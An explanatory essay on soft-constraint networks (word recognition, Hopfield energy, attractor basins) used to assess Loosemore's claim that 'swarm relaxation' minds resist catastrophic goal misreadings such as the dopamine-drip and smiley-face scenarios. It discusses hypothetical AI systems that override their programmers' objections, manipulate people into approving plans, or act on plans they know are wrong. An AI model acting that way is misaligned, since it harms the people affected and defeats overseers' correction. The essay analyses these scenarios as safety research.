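# Do systems of many soft constraints resist catastrophic misreadings of their goals?

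## What are soft constraints, and how does a network settle them?

A soft constraint, or weak constraint, is a graded preference for two parts of a system to agree or to disagree. Other preferences can outweigh it. A hard constraint rules out any state that breaks it, however well that state satisfies the other constraints. Since the late 1970s, cognitive scientists and physicists have studied networks that reach an answer by settling many soft constraints together, with no single rule determining the result.

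Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, brought the idea into the debate over AI safety. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he coined the name "swarm relaxation" for a mind whose thinking and motives both work this way. He argued that such a mind would not be prone to a much-discussed disaster in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. His argument depends on what these networks do when they settle.

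### Rules and preferences

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) argue that readers combine grammar with what they know about the world to interpret a sentence. They compare "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York" with "I saw the sheep grazing in the field." Grammar allows the final phrase in each to describe either the speaker or the thing seen. Readers use what they know about canyons and sheep to work out that the speaker is flying and the sheep are grazing. A hard rule that always attached the phrase to the speaker, or always to the thing seen, would get one of the two sentences wrong.

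A later word can even influence how people hear an earlier one. McClelland and colleagues describe an experiment by Isenberg and others, who played listeners a sound halfway between "to" and "the". Listeners heard "the" when the next word was "joke", which people think of first as a noun, and "to" when it was "drive".

The research tradition that grew up around examples like these is called parallel distributed processing, or PDP. A PDP model consists of many simple units. Each unit has a number, called its activation, and sends excitatory or inhibitory signals to other units. Often a unit stands for a hypothesis, such as that the third letter of a word is R, and its activation is roughly the strength of that hypothesis. In other models a unit stands for a goal or an action, such as typing a letter or moving the left index finger.

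The connection between two units has a weight, which is the soft constraint. A positive weight means the units' hypotheses support each other, a negative weight means they compete, and the size of the weight is how important the constraint is. External input supplies evidence, and a unit's bias represents how plausible its hypothesis is before any evidence arrives.

Usually no state satisfies every constraint, so the task is to satisfy as many of the most important ones as possible. Minsky and Papert called this the best match problem in 1969. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a handbook chapter with software for experimenting on such networks, describes weak (soft) constraints as "desiderata that ought to be satisfied". An experimenter can also add a hard constraint by clamping a unit, which fixes it on or off for the whole run, whatever the other units do. Graded input acts as another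 soft constraint.

### Reading a smudged word

An early and influential example came from the psychology of reading. People identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) describes a program written to explain why. Its units stand for visual features (mostly line segments), for letters in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Letters excite the words that contain them and inhibit the others. Words inhibit one another, because only one word can occupy one place. Active words in turn excite their own letters.

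In their worked example, the display shows W, O and R clearly, plus a fourth letter with a part missing, whose visible features fit K and R equally well. The activations of the K and R units begin to rise together. WORK is the only word in the program's vocabulary that fits everything on display, so its unit becomes more active and its feedback raises the activation of K. R gets no such help because WORR is not a word. K's activation approaches about 0.8, while R's levels off well below that. The unit for WORD, which fits most of the evidence, rises for a while and then falls under competition from WORK. The program contains no rule that an ambiguous letter must complete a word.

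People also see letters better in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. The program reproduces this effect without any rule about what English spelling allows. MAVE partly activates several real words that share most of its letters, and their combined feedback produces the advantage.

How soft a constraint is in practice depends on the connection weights. McClelland and Rumelhart set the excitation from a feature to a matching letter at 0.005 and the inhibition from a feature to a non-matching letter at 0.15. Their letters have 14 possible features. Thirteen matches add up to only 0.065, so a single mismatch outweighs them all and in effect rules the letter out, even though the constraint is formally soft.

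McClelland later acknowledged Massaro's criticism that, as a theory of reading, the model failed to account for some data that simple Bayesian reasoning captured easily. The model is still a clear demonstration that behaviour can look lawful when the program contains only weighted preferences.

### Why the network stops

A network of over a thousand units that all influence one another might never settle. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield found conditions under which it must. He assigned a single number, called the energy, to each state of the whole network and showed that under these conditions the updates can only lower it.

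Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the version that is easiest to follow, in which the state sᵢ of each unit is either +1 or −1. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight between units i and j, and let bᵢ be the push that unit i receives from outside the network, with any bias included. Then

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ

The first sum runs over all i and j with i ≠ j, so it counts every pair twice, and the factor of one half corrects for this. Energy measures how badly a state violates the constraints, so lower is better. If two units share a positive weight, the pair lowers E when their states agree and raises it when they differ. A negative weight has the opposite effect. PDP authors often reverse the sign of E and call it "goodness", so they describe the network as climbing, while physicists describe it as descending.

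The network changes one unit at a time. Pick a unit i and add up everything that bears on it:

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ

The unit becomes +1 if this net input is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the input is exactly zero, the simplest tie-breaking convention is to leave the unit unchanged.

The terms of E that involve unit i sum to −sᵢhᵢ. If only that unit flips, the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only when its state and its net input have opposite signs, so this product is negative and every flip lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. Since the energy falls with each flip, the network can never return to an earlier state. A network of N units has only 2ᴺ states, so the flipping eventually stops.

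This process of repeated mutual adjustment is called relaxation. It provably ends in a local minimum, a state in which no single flip would improve the fit. This is generally not the best state overall.

The argument leans on three assumptions, and two-unit networks are enough to show what goes wrong without the main ones. Give two units a weight of +1, start them in opposite states and update both at the same instant. Each takes on the other's old state, so they swap, and they go on swapping forever. Next, drop the requirement that the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 equal the weight from 2 to 1. Let unit 1 copy unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1. Even with updates one at a time, this pair never comes to rest. (The remaining assumption is that no unit has a connection to itself.)

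Real models often break the symmetry condition. In the word program, the excitation from letters to words is 0.07 and from words to letters 0.30, so Hopfield's proof does not cover the program. Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in a network of 30 units. Most runs still settled into a stable state, though a few fell into a simple cycle and others wandered in a small region around one state.

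### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state the network returns to after a small disturbance. In a Hopfield network, the attractors are the local minima of the energy. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network settles into that attractor.

A model of the Necker cube shows how a network settles soft constraints. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see as facing one way or the other, never halfway. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and colleagues, 1986) models it with 16 units, eight for each reading. Units that belong to the same reading support their neighbours, and units that make rival claims about the same corner inhibit each other. If every unit is either on or off, the network has 65,536 possible states, but when it started with all units off,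 it settled into one of the two proper readings almost every time. It occasionally settled into an impossible cube with two front faces, but only when the external input was stronger. This was an early example of the unintended stable states that such networks can have.

When the drawing is neutral, the random order of updates decides which reading wins. But when Rumelhart and colleagues gave extra input to the units for the left-facing cube, roughly as if someone had shaded that face, the landscape had only one major peak left.

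They also distinguish the height of a peak from the size of the region around it, or its basin, which are easy to confuse when picturing hills and valleys. The height (or in Hopfield's terms, the depth of a valley) measures how well the state satisfies the constraints. The size of the basin determines how likely the network is to end up there. More starting states can lead to a mediocre interpretation with a wide basin than to an excellent one with a narrow basin.

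### Writing patterns into the weights

McClelland and Rumelhart chose the weights of the word program themselves, whereas a Hopfield network gets its weights from examples. Hopfield wanted a memory that retrieves a whole item from a fragment of it. His example was the reference for a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference, and an ideal memory would also retrieve it from the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield reported that the network recovers an entire memory from any sufficiently large part of it.

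The storage rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity leaves lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Write a pattern as a list of +1s and −1s, with ξᵢ the entry for unit i. For N units,

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where the sum runs over all the patterns to store. Each pattern in which two units have the same sign adds a little to the weight between them, and each pattern in which they differ takes a little away.

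It is easy to check that this works with a single stored pattern. If the network is in that pattern and receives no external input, the net input to unit i is ξᵢ(N−1)/N, which has the same sign as the unit's current state. No unit flips, so the pattern is an attractor. Further patterns are added to the same weights, and no single weight contains a readable copy of any pattern. The patterns also interfere with one another, which limits how many a network can hold.

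The overlap between the network's current state and a stored pattern measures progress during recall. It is the average of their entry-by-entry products, which is 1 when the two are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units, then flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, which reduced the overlap to 0.44. The network settled back to the original pattern without an error.

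In Hopfield's simulations, basins had no sharp edge. A network of 30 units with five stored patterns returned to the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when it started within five flips of it. Farther out, the success rate fell smoothly, to about 20% at twelve flips.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Three units are enough to show the property that matters most for a misread instruction. In this example, every pair has a weight of +1 and there is no external input yet. This is a Hopfield network that stores one pattern, all plus, with the factor 1/N dropped for simplicity.

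When all three units have the same sign, each pair contributes −1 and the energy is −3. In each of the other six states, one unit differs from the other two, so two pairs contribute +1 and one contributes −1, for a total of +1. The all-minus state has the same energy as the stored one because reversing every sign leaves the products sᵢsⱼ unchanged. If units keep their current values in a tie, all three end up with the sign that the majority had at the start.

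Suppose the units stand for three aspects of an instruction, and the speaker meant "plus" on all three. Some evidence for plus arrives as an input to unit 1 only.

| State | Energy, no input | Energy, input 0.5 | Energy, input 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plus | −3 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Unit 1 plus, at least one other minus (3 states) | +1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unit 1 minus, at least one other plus (3 states) | +1 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
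| All minus | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

An input of 0.5 breaks the tie in favor of the intended reading, all-plus, which has an energy of −3.5 against −2.5 for all-minus. But a network already in the all-minus state stays there. The net input is −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 to unit 1 and −2 to each of units 2 and 3, so no unit flips. Reaching all-plus would take three flips, and relaxation can't make the first one because it never raises the energy, while flipping even unit 1 would raise it from −2.5 to +0.5.

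The state a network settles into therefore depends on its starting point as well as its input. With the same input of 0.5, a network that starts with any two of its units at plus settles on all-plus.

To dislodge the all-minus state, the input to unit 1 has to exceed 2, the combined pull of the other two units. At 2.5, unit 1 has a net input of +0.5 and flips to plus. Units 2 and 3 then each have one neighbour pulling towards plus and one towards minus, so their net input is zero. Under the convention that a unit with zero net input keeps its state, the network gets stuck with one unit at plus and two at minus, at an energy of −1.5, although the all-plus state has an energy of −5.5. If a coin toss breaks ties, or if either of the remaining units gets even a slight push of its own towards plus, the network goes on to all-plus.

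The threshold grows with the number of units. With 101 units and all weights at +1, evidence that reached only one unit would have to exceed 100 to flip that unit. The same arithmetic holds with the signs reversed, so a network in the all-plus state resists misleading negative evidence as firmly as one in the all-minus state resists positive evidence.

### Misreading a goal and not caring about it

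If the states of a network stand for interpretations of an instruction, then misreading the instruction means settling into the wrong attractor. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a failure in these terms, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. In Yudkowsky's example, someone trains a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones and builds it into a powerful AI as its measure of happiness. He suggested that if a tiny picture of a smiley face falls into the same attractor as a smiling person, the AI could end up tiling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

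Most misreadings are harmless. A *catastrophic misreading* is an interpretation of a goal that meets three conditions: it is badly wrong, the system holds it firmly, and the system acts on it before anyone corrects it. A machine that proposes dopamine drips but drops the idea at the first objection has read its goal very badly, but it doesn't hold that reading firmly. A machine that clings to a mistaken view of which music people enjoy holds its reading firmly, but the reading isn't badly wrong. In the three-unit network, firmness can be measured by how much contrary input the wrong reading survives, which is any input to unit 1 below 2. The energy function doesn't determine whether the system acts too early, because it doesn't specify when settling ends and action begins.

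A machine might also work out correctly what people mean by happiness, predict correctly that they would hate the drip, and install it anyway. Loosemore's nanny starts with a different failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a follow-up essay from 2015, describes it as having good intentions, so its mistake lies in how it interprets them. In the 2014 paper, the programmers tell the nanny that its plan results from a design error. On Loosemore's account, the disaster goes ahead only if the machine replies "I don't care." By then the programmers have explained what they meant, and if the machine has understood them, a better interpretation would not help.

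The two failures occur in different parts of a network. McClelland and colleagues allow some units to stand for hypotheses and others for goals and actions. An interpretation is a pattern over the hypothesis units, and its effect on behaviour depends on the weights connecting those units to the goal and action units. If those weights are zero, the network can settle on exactly what people meant without changing what the machine does.

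## Why would many weak constraints prevent a catastrophic misreading?

Loosemore was attacking stories in which people give a very powerful machine a well-meant goal and it does something monstrous. In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined that a computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that a superintelligence with the goal of human happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia.

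In a later version of his galaxy of smiley faces example, Yudkowsky explained how the failure could happen. Engineers train a neural network on a million images, each labeled "happiness" or "not happiness". If none of the images contains a molecule-sized smiley face, he argued, nobody can assume that the simplest boundary around the happy examples will exclude such faces. The machine would seem to work during development and go wrong only once it could make the faces itself.

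Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticizing, thought this absurd because the machine in the story is clever enough to take over a galaxy, yet can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore had the same reaction and tried to work out what sort of machine could have both traits. He concluded that the stories assume one particular design, and that a different design would not behave this way.

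### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore calls the first design "Canonical Logical AI". Its core contains symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world. Logical machinery combines the symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth and derives new statements from old ones. Goals are also statements, such as "maximize human happiness", which a planner breaks into subgoals. A utility function scores every possible state of the world by how desirable it is, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected score.

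In swarm relaxation, a single unit may represent nothing specific, and it may contain active machinery. The system's motives also work by relaxation, so no single line instructs it to "maximize happiness". Any utilities it computes play no pivotal role. By design, then, what such a machine does should match what it understands. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* concedes that nobody had built one, though Loosemore counts seven billion human beings as working examples.

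Loosemore places logical systems and swarm relaxation at opposite ends of a scale. Programmers routinely add "sanity checks" to logical systems. For instance, a program that has to cut a search short may check whether its hasty answer conflicts with the rest of what it knows. Loosemore regards each check as a weak constraint on one piece of reasoning. If programmers keep adding them, they eventually get a swarm relaxation system, in which the checks do all the reasoning.

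In his 2015 blog post *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala recalls that he couldn't at first see Loosemore's point, partly because he knew that he and others who used these thought experiments weren't assuming a logical machine. Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine is even built around a neural network. Loosemore's definition does allow neural networks as subsystems outside the logical core, but in that case the smiley-face machine's problem is less its logic than the fact that everything it does depends on the output of one component.

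### The argument, step by step

The 2014 paper gives only an outline of how weak constraints would help. Loosemore supplied most of the rest in long comments under the 2015 essay, many of them replies to a commenter called Jessicat. The full case runs like this:

1. A disastrous plan conflicts with a mass of things the machine already knows.
2. A weak-constraint system brings that knowledge to bear on every plan it considers.
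3. Each constraint is small and independent of the others, so no single error can dominate the result.
4. Systems that build their concepts out of such constraints converge on the same concepts.
5. There will therefore be no "Gotcha cases", in which a machine's concept seems to match the human one and then turns out, in some peculiar situation, to be disastrously different.

In the drip example, Loosemore lists the evidence the machine would have. People scream, which any knowledgeable system would recognize as a sign of unhappiness. They beg it to stop and explain that happiness only makes sense in relation to everything else people want. He insists that the argument doesn't depend on the machine sharing human morals, since the plan conflicts with the machine's own knowledge of what the words in its goal mean.

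A logical planner could store all of that knowledge and never use it, if its reasoning from goal to plan didn't happen to involve it. In a relaxation network, a plan loses support if it doesn't fit the other things it is connected to. Jessicat worried that a machine told not to force people into things might not count psychological manipulation as force. Loosemore replied that nobody would have to remember to add it, because manipulation is linked to intentional deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness, and those links would count against the plan.

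### No single point of failure

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its breakdown alone brings down the whole system. Loosemore considers any explicit goal statement or strict decision rule a single point of failure. Jessicat gave the example of a machine that looks for plans which people, after hearing an explanation, would say they understand. A powerful search under that rule will find plans that manipulate people into saying they understand. Loosemore agreed about the danger but argued that it supported his view, because the rule is a strong constraint and a swarm relaxation system would not contain one.

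Combining many constraints can greatly reduce errors, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that a machine relies on one rule, which gives the wrong verdict in one case out of ten. If the machine instead follows the majority of 101 equally weighted constraints, each of which is wrong in one case out of ten, independently of the rest, it errs only when at least 51 of them are wrong together. The chance of that is less than one in a billion billion.

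Loosemore relied on the same reasoning when another commenter suggested that the machine might weigh its constraints badly and sterilize everyone. For that to happen, he answered, most of the constraints involved, "probably thousands of them", would have to fail at once and independently. (Jessicat doubted that the errors would be independent, and he agreed that this was exactly where they differed.)

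The constraints also have to be weak in effect, not only in form. Loosemore's favorite early example is McClelland and Rumelhart's word-recognition program, which he describes as consisting entirely of weak constraints. Yet in that program, a single mismatched feature outweighs thirteen matching ones. A designer or a training process can give one soft constraint enough weight to override the others, and then the system has a single point of failure again.

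### Molecules in a gas

Loosemore uses an analogy from physics to explain why small errors should stay small. The pressure of a gas comes from the impacts of its molecules, and a smaller group of molecules contributes less. A liter of air at room temperature holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If a million of them went missing, the pressure would change by less than one part in 10¹⁶. He says the effect of smaller and smaller groups of the constraints that define a concept likewise "can be guaranteed to converge to zero".

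Loosemore wanted this to replace a formal proof of safety, which he considered hopeless. Such a proof would need a full specification of friendly behaviour. The specification would be about as large as the system itself and would have bugs, so someone would first have to verify it against another specification. Physicists avoid this kind of regress with gases by making very precise statements about the whole, even though individual atoms move unpredictably. Loosemore adds the condition that no single element can take over the behaviour of the ensemble.

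The analogy works well for anything that resembles a sum or an average, but it's much less clear that a settled interpretation does. In a network of 101 units with every weight at +1 and no outside input, all the units end at plus if 51 start there, and all end at minus if only 50 do. A single unit, which contributes about 1% of the total, can therefore decide the outcome. From most starting states one unit makes no difference, as the analogy suggests, but near the border between two basins a small change can alter the final state.

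### Would two minds mean the same thing?

Jessicat's deeper worry was that a machine's concepts might match human ones on many examples but differ sharply on a few. Loosemore called this "alien semantics" and made up an exaggerated example of it. Travelers meet a people whose language has a verb that seems to mean "cook", because it is used for rice, bread, meat and even tea. Then they discover that it also covers carving initials on a tree and smashing someone's head with a rock. The speakers insist that all of these are one concept.

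Loosemore held that a catastrophic misreading cannot happen between minds whose concepts are large clusters of weak constraints. If two such concepts, A and B, overlap substantially, one can add translator concepts that bridge their differences until some concept Z covers both as special cases. He claimed that this can always be done without leaving Gotcha cases for later. He also expected separate systems of this kind to drift towards the same concepts. In his account, engineers would raise the machine from a "baby state", keeping its motives in step with theirs and watching for deviations, so they would not have to decode a finished alien mind.

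This looks like the weakest part of the case. To build Z, someone has to know where A and B differ, but a Gotcha case is a difference nobody has noticed. So the claim must be that any unnoticed difference will be minor. Loosemore's support for this is again the gas analogy.

### A guarantee and no guarantees

In the same exchange with Jessicat, Loosemore wrote that with weak-constraint systems "you CANNOT have mathematical assurances or guarantees of correct behavior." He thought this drawback was worth accepting. He borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's phrase "unreasonably effective" to say that such systems work far better than any known mathematics predicts.

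This seems to conflict with a guaranteed convergence to zero. The two can be reconciled, because he makes an exception for general statements about ensembles. Perhaps one can prove mathematically that small groups of constraints have small effects on the whole, but not that any particular decision is right. That position would be consistent, but it would leave the "no Gotcha cases" claim without its guarantee, because a promise that no disastrous exception will ever occur is a promise about correct behaviour.

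The absence of Gotcha cases was still a conjecture in 2015. When another commenter asked to see the mathematics, Loosemore said he was still working on the proof. He expected it to look like statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from its molecules. He doubted that existing convergence theorems from topology would help, because his constraints can join more than two concepts and can have structure of their own. Hopfield's proof doesn't cover such constraints as it stands either, since it assumes symmetric links between pairs of units. It also shows only that a network settles, not that it settles on what someone meant.

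### It would have failed much earlier

Loosemore has another argument that doesn't depend on the gas analogy or the converging concepts. If a machine would ignore overwhelming evidence about the drip, it would probably have done the same sort of thing throughout its development, and then it would never have become superintelligent.

Sotala, who had written for MIRI about the dangers of AI, came to accept this after long discussions with Loosemore on Facebook, and his version is the clearest. In it, programmers test a machine on harder and harder requests, such as putting a red block on a green one, then turning off the lights, then writing a sonnet. When they ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, it answers that this wouldn't scan. Each request takes more knowledge of what the programmers have in mind. A machine that could ignore as much context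 as the drip plan requires would fail these tests, for example by writing a sonnet when told to move the block.

Sotala, who is on the other side of the debate, conceded that the literal drip scenario is very unlikely and that many of the standard thought experiments mislead in the same way. This conclusion applies to any design, logical or not.

A commenter under *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* with a background in numerical optimization recalled George Dantzig's attempt to compute an ideal weight-loss diet, in which the program's suggestions included 500 gallons of vinegar. The program was very good at solving the problem as stated, but it had no common sense. Loosemore would presumably answer that such a program couldn't outwit anyone. That is true of Dantzig's program, but the example does show that a system can be very powerful at one kind of task without any grasp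 of context.

The other worry is that a machine might misread its goal in unfamiliar cases. Vadim, a commenter on Sotala's post, pointed out that engineers measure errors on situations like those in training, whereas a machine that acts on the world creates new situations. If mind-altering drugs never came up in training, "maximize dopamine in the brain" might fit every example. Sotala replied that hardly anyone learns about dopamine drips in childhood either, yet most people reject the idea as soon as they hear it, so whatever they learned from ordinary cases must carry over. Vadim thought that people almost certainly have an extra source of information, possibly inborn, that a machine would lack. Sotala had already listed this among the things that could go wrong. So the competence argument makes crude misreadings implausible, but it can't by itself rule out a reading that agrees with the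 human one on every order the programmers thought to give.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

In the rest of his case, Loosemore attacks the rival design. He argues that the nanny would go ahead over its programmers' protests only if it followed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong once it has reached a conclusion. The doctrine applies even if the conclusion is a probability.

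In a comment under the 2015 essay, Loosemore spelled out the definition in five parts. The machine decides on a plan. It knows that a great deal of evidence shows the plan is inconsistent with the goal meant to justify it. Such a large inconsistency would normally be a sign that the planner is faulty. The machine knows that its planner can be faulty. It carries out the plan anyway.

His more everyday example is a robot gardener whose planner concludes that it should pick strawberries with a flamethrower. The robot lights the flamethrower even though it knows what strawberries are for, knows that these will be burnt to charcoal, and hears the people in the kitchen shouting. An ordinary well-designed machine would instead go into a safe mode and call for help.

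Loosemore calls this design incoherent, and when a commenter pressed him, he gave three meanings for the word:

- The machine has a contradiction at the center of its beliefs, and nobody has explained how its logic survives that.
- A superintelligence that understood such a damaging flaw in itself would do something about it. (Loosemore predicts that it would redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.)
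- Nobody has explained why the flaw shows up with "make humans happy" and not with a million other goals, which is the competence argument again.

Loosemore's charge of contradiction is weaker than he makes it sound. If a machine believes its planner can be wrong but carries out the planner's output regardless, he treats that behaviour as an implicit belief that the planner is infallible. But a badly engineered machine could act this way without contradicting itself, simply because nothing connects its doubts to its actions.

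The doctrine also blurs the difference between misreading a goal and not caring about it. One commenter noticed that Loosemore's descriptions fit both a machine that wrongly thinks its plan is correct and one that sees the plan is wrong but is compelled to carry it out. Loosemore said he meant something close to the second. But that machine has understood the goal, and his critics at MIRI would say that it knows and doesn't care. Weak constraints can help there only if they govern the machine's motives as well as its beliefs. Even a decisive refutation of the logical nanny would leave open whether a swarm relaxation system is any safer.

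### What has to be true

Loosemore's conclusion depends on a number of claims that one can check separately:

- The system has the relevant knowledge, and that knowledge affects every plan, including plans unlike any it has considered before.
- No constraint, and no small group of constraints, has enough influence to decide the outcome alone.
- The constraints fail independently, so that errors cancel out instead of adding up.
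- The state that best fits all the constraints is the one people intended, and the network actually reaches it from wherever it starts.
- This stays true as the system learns more, and when someone deliberately looks for inputs that break it.
- Systems that learn separately arrive at the same concepts as people, in strange cases as well as familiar ones.
- Success at ordinary tasks is good evidence of a correct reading in situations that the machine's own actions create.
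- Objections reach the system, and change its interpretation, before it acts.
- What the system understands determines what it does.

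## Do the constraints fail independently?

In the comments under *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Jessicat doubted that the constraints' errors are uncorrelated. Loosemore replied that there is "extreme independence between the constraints", but gave no measurement to support this.

In engineering, components are independent if one can break while the others keep working. Loosemore's constraints may well be independent in this sense, but his argument depends on statistical independence, which means that an error in one constraint doesn't make errors in the others more likely. Two thermometers in the same sunny window are independent only in the engineering sense, because either can break without affecting the other, but the sun makes both read too high.

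The drip example shows how this could happen to a machine. Loosemore lists screams, pleas and explanations as evidence against the plan. Suppose the machine has learned from medical records that frightened patients often resist a treatment and are grateful afterwards. That belief, which is often true, would lead the machine to discount all three objections, even though they look separate.

### What correlation costs

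A majority vote of quite poor constraints can be very reliable if they err independently. This holds even if each of the 101 constraints in the earlier example is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the share of wrong votes exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent votes. A wrong majority needs a share just over 0.5 when the expected share is 0.3, so t is at least 0.2 and the bound is about 0.03%. The exact chance is lower, around one in 77,000.

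Now let every pair of errors have the same correlation r. If a single error has variance σ², the average of n errors has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n−1)r). An average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of constraints:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, when Leslie Kish applied it to samples of people who resemble their neighbours.

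| Constraints | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of constraints cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 would look negligible on a scatter plot, but it makes ten thousand constraints equivalent to about ten independent ones, and another 990,000 would add almost nothing. For ten thousand constraints to be equivalent to even five thousand independent ones, r would have to be about 0.0001, so "extreme independence" is a fair description of what Loosemore needs.

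### A floor that more constraints cannot lower

The effective number describes how much an average varies. It doesn't directly give the chance of a wrong decision, which depends on where the correlation comes from.

Suppose that in 5% of situations something misleads all the constraints together, such as a shortcut they all learned from the same training data. The rest of the time they err independently at the old rate of 30%. A majority of 101 constraints is then wrong about 5% of the time. That figure stays about the same with ten thousand constraints, or ten billion, because extra votes only help in situations where the constraints err independently. The pairwise correlation in this example is about 0.10, the same as in the last column of the table.

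The same correlation can also be harmless. Suppose half of all situations are easy, with each constraint wrong 18.2% of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 48.8% of the time. The average error rate and the correlation are practically the same as before. But a typical constraint is now more likely to be right than wrong in every situation, so the majority's error rate approaches zero as constraints are added. With ten thousand constraints, it is about 0.4%.

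This gives Loosemore a better position than the one he took. He doesn't need extreme independence if he can show that no situation pushes most of the constraints in the wrong direction at once. That is still hard to show, and harder if someone is searching for inputs that push them all in one direction.

### Gases and magnets

The gas analogy can be tested in the same way. The pressure of a gas is steady because the random motions of its molecules mostly cancel. For N independent molecules, the relative fluctuations are roughly 1/√N, which is less than one part in 10¹¹ for a liter of air.

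Real molecules attract and collide with one another, so they aren't independent, but this hardly matters because each is correlated only with those close by. If each of ten thousand constraints has a correlation of 0.1 with fifty neighbours and none with the rest, together they are equivalent to about 1,670 independent constraints. With ten times as many constraints and still fifty neighbours each, that number would also be ten times as large. Loosemore's analogy works under these conditions.

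Density fluctuations in a fluid no longer cancel at the usual rate near a critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between a liquid and its vapor disappears. Correlations there extend over distances far larger than the gaps between molecules. Patches of high and low density grow big enough to scatter light, which turns a clear fluid milky.

Errors in linked concepts are unlikely to be correlated only locally. Loosemore wants distantly related knowledge to bear on every plan, and he relies on chains of links such as the one from manipulation through deception to harm. If those links can carry a correction that far, they can presumably carry a mistake as well.

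A settled network is more like a magnet than a gas. The network of 101 units with every weight at +1 is a textbook model of a magnet. Each unit is a tiny magnet that lowers the energy by pointing the same way as the others. At high temperature, heat keeps the units disordered and their directions average out. Below a transition temperature, most of them line up in one direction or the other. Relaxation that never raises the energy corresponds to a temperature of absolute zero, where the model is least like a disordered gas.

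### Does settling create the correlation?

In the same reply to Jessicat, Loosemore described weak-constraint systems as making "the greatest possible attempt to find a state of mutual consistency". Units that adjust to one another until they are consistent can hardly remain independent.

In an evenly connected network this does no damage. Suppose each of the 101 units independently has a 30% chance of starting in the wrong state. The network settles on whatever the majority was at the start, so all the units end up wrong about once in 77,000 runs. Their errors are now perfectly correlated, so the 101 units count as only one vote, but that vote is very reliable because every unit contributed to it. It would be a mistake to treat the agreement of the units after settling as further evidence.

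Uneven connections can let one unit override the evidence of many others. Suppose one unit, the hub, has a link of weight 2 to each of a hundred outer units, which have no links among themselves. Each outer unit has its own evidence, an input of size 1 that points the wrong way 30% of the time, and starts in the state that evidence favors. The hub has no evidence and starts in the wrong state 30% of the time. Because the link to the hub outweighs a unit's own evidence, each outer unit takes the hub's current state when it updates.

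If the hub updates first, it adopts the majority answer of the other hundred units, which is almost certainly right. But if about 29 of them copy a wrong hub before it updates, they and the units whose own evidence was wrong form a majority, and the hub stays wrong. With updates in random order, this happens in about five out of seven runs in which the hub starts wrong. Overall, the network ends up wrong about 21% of the time, while a simple majority count of the same evidence would almost never be wrong.

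Loosemore could object that the hub is the kind of single point of failure he wants to avoid. He would be right, but nobody wrote the hub in as a rule. A network that learns its own weights could develop such hubs, and a concept like "harm" has many neighbours.

Something similar happens when language models discuss a question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They formed teams of up to thirty copies of one model. In the first round the copies worked separately. After the model's average error on each question was subtracted, the copies' remaining errors were practically uncorrelated, so in that sense the copies were independent.

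Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been centered on the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%. About 91% of the variance in the errors came from the average error on each question, which all the copies shared. The copies then read one another's answers and revised their own for three rounds, which cut the spread within a team by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much.

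### Different models, the same mistakes

Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, so comparing models from different developers is a better test of independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Shared developers and architectures explained some of this, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

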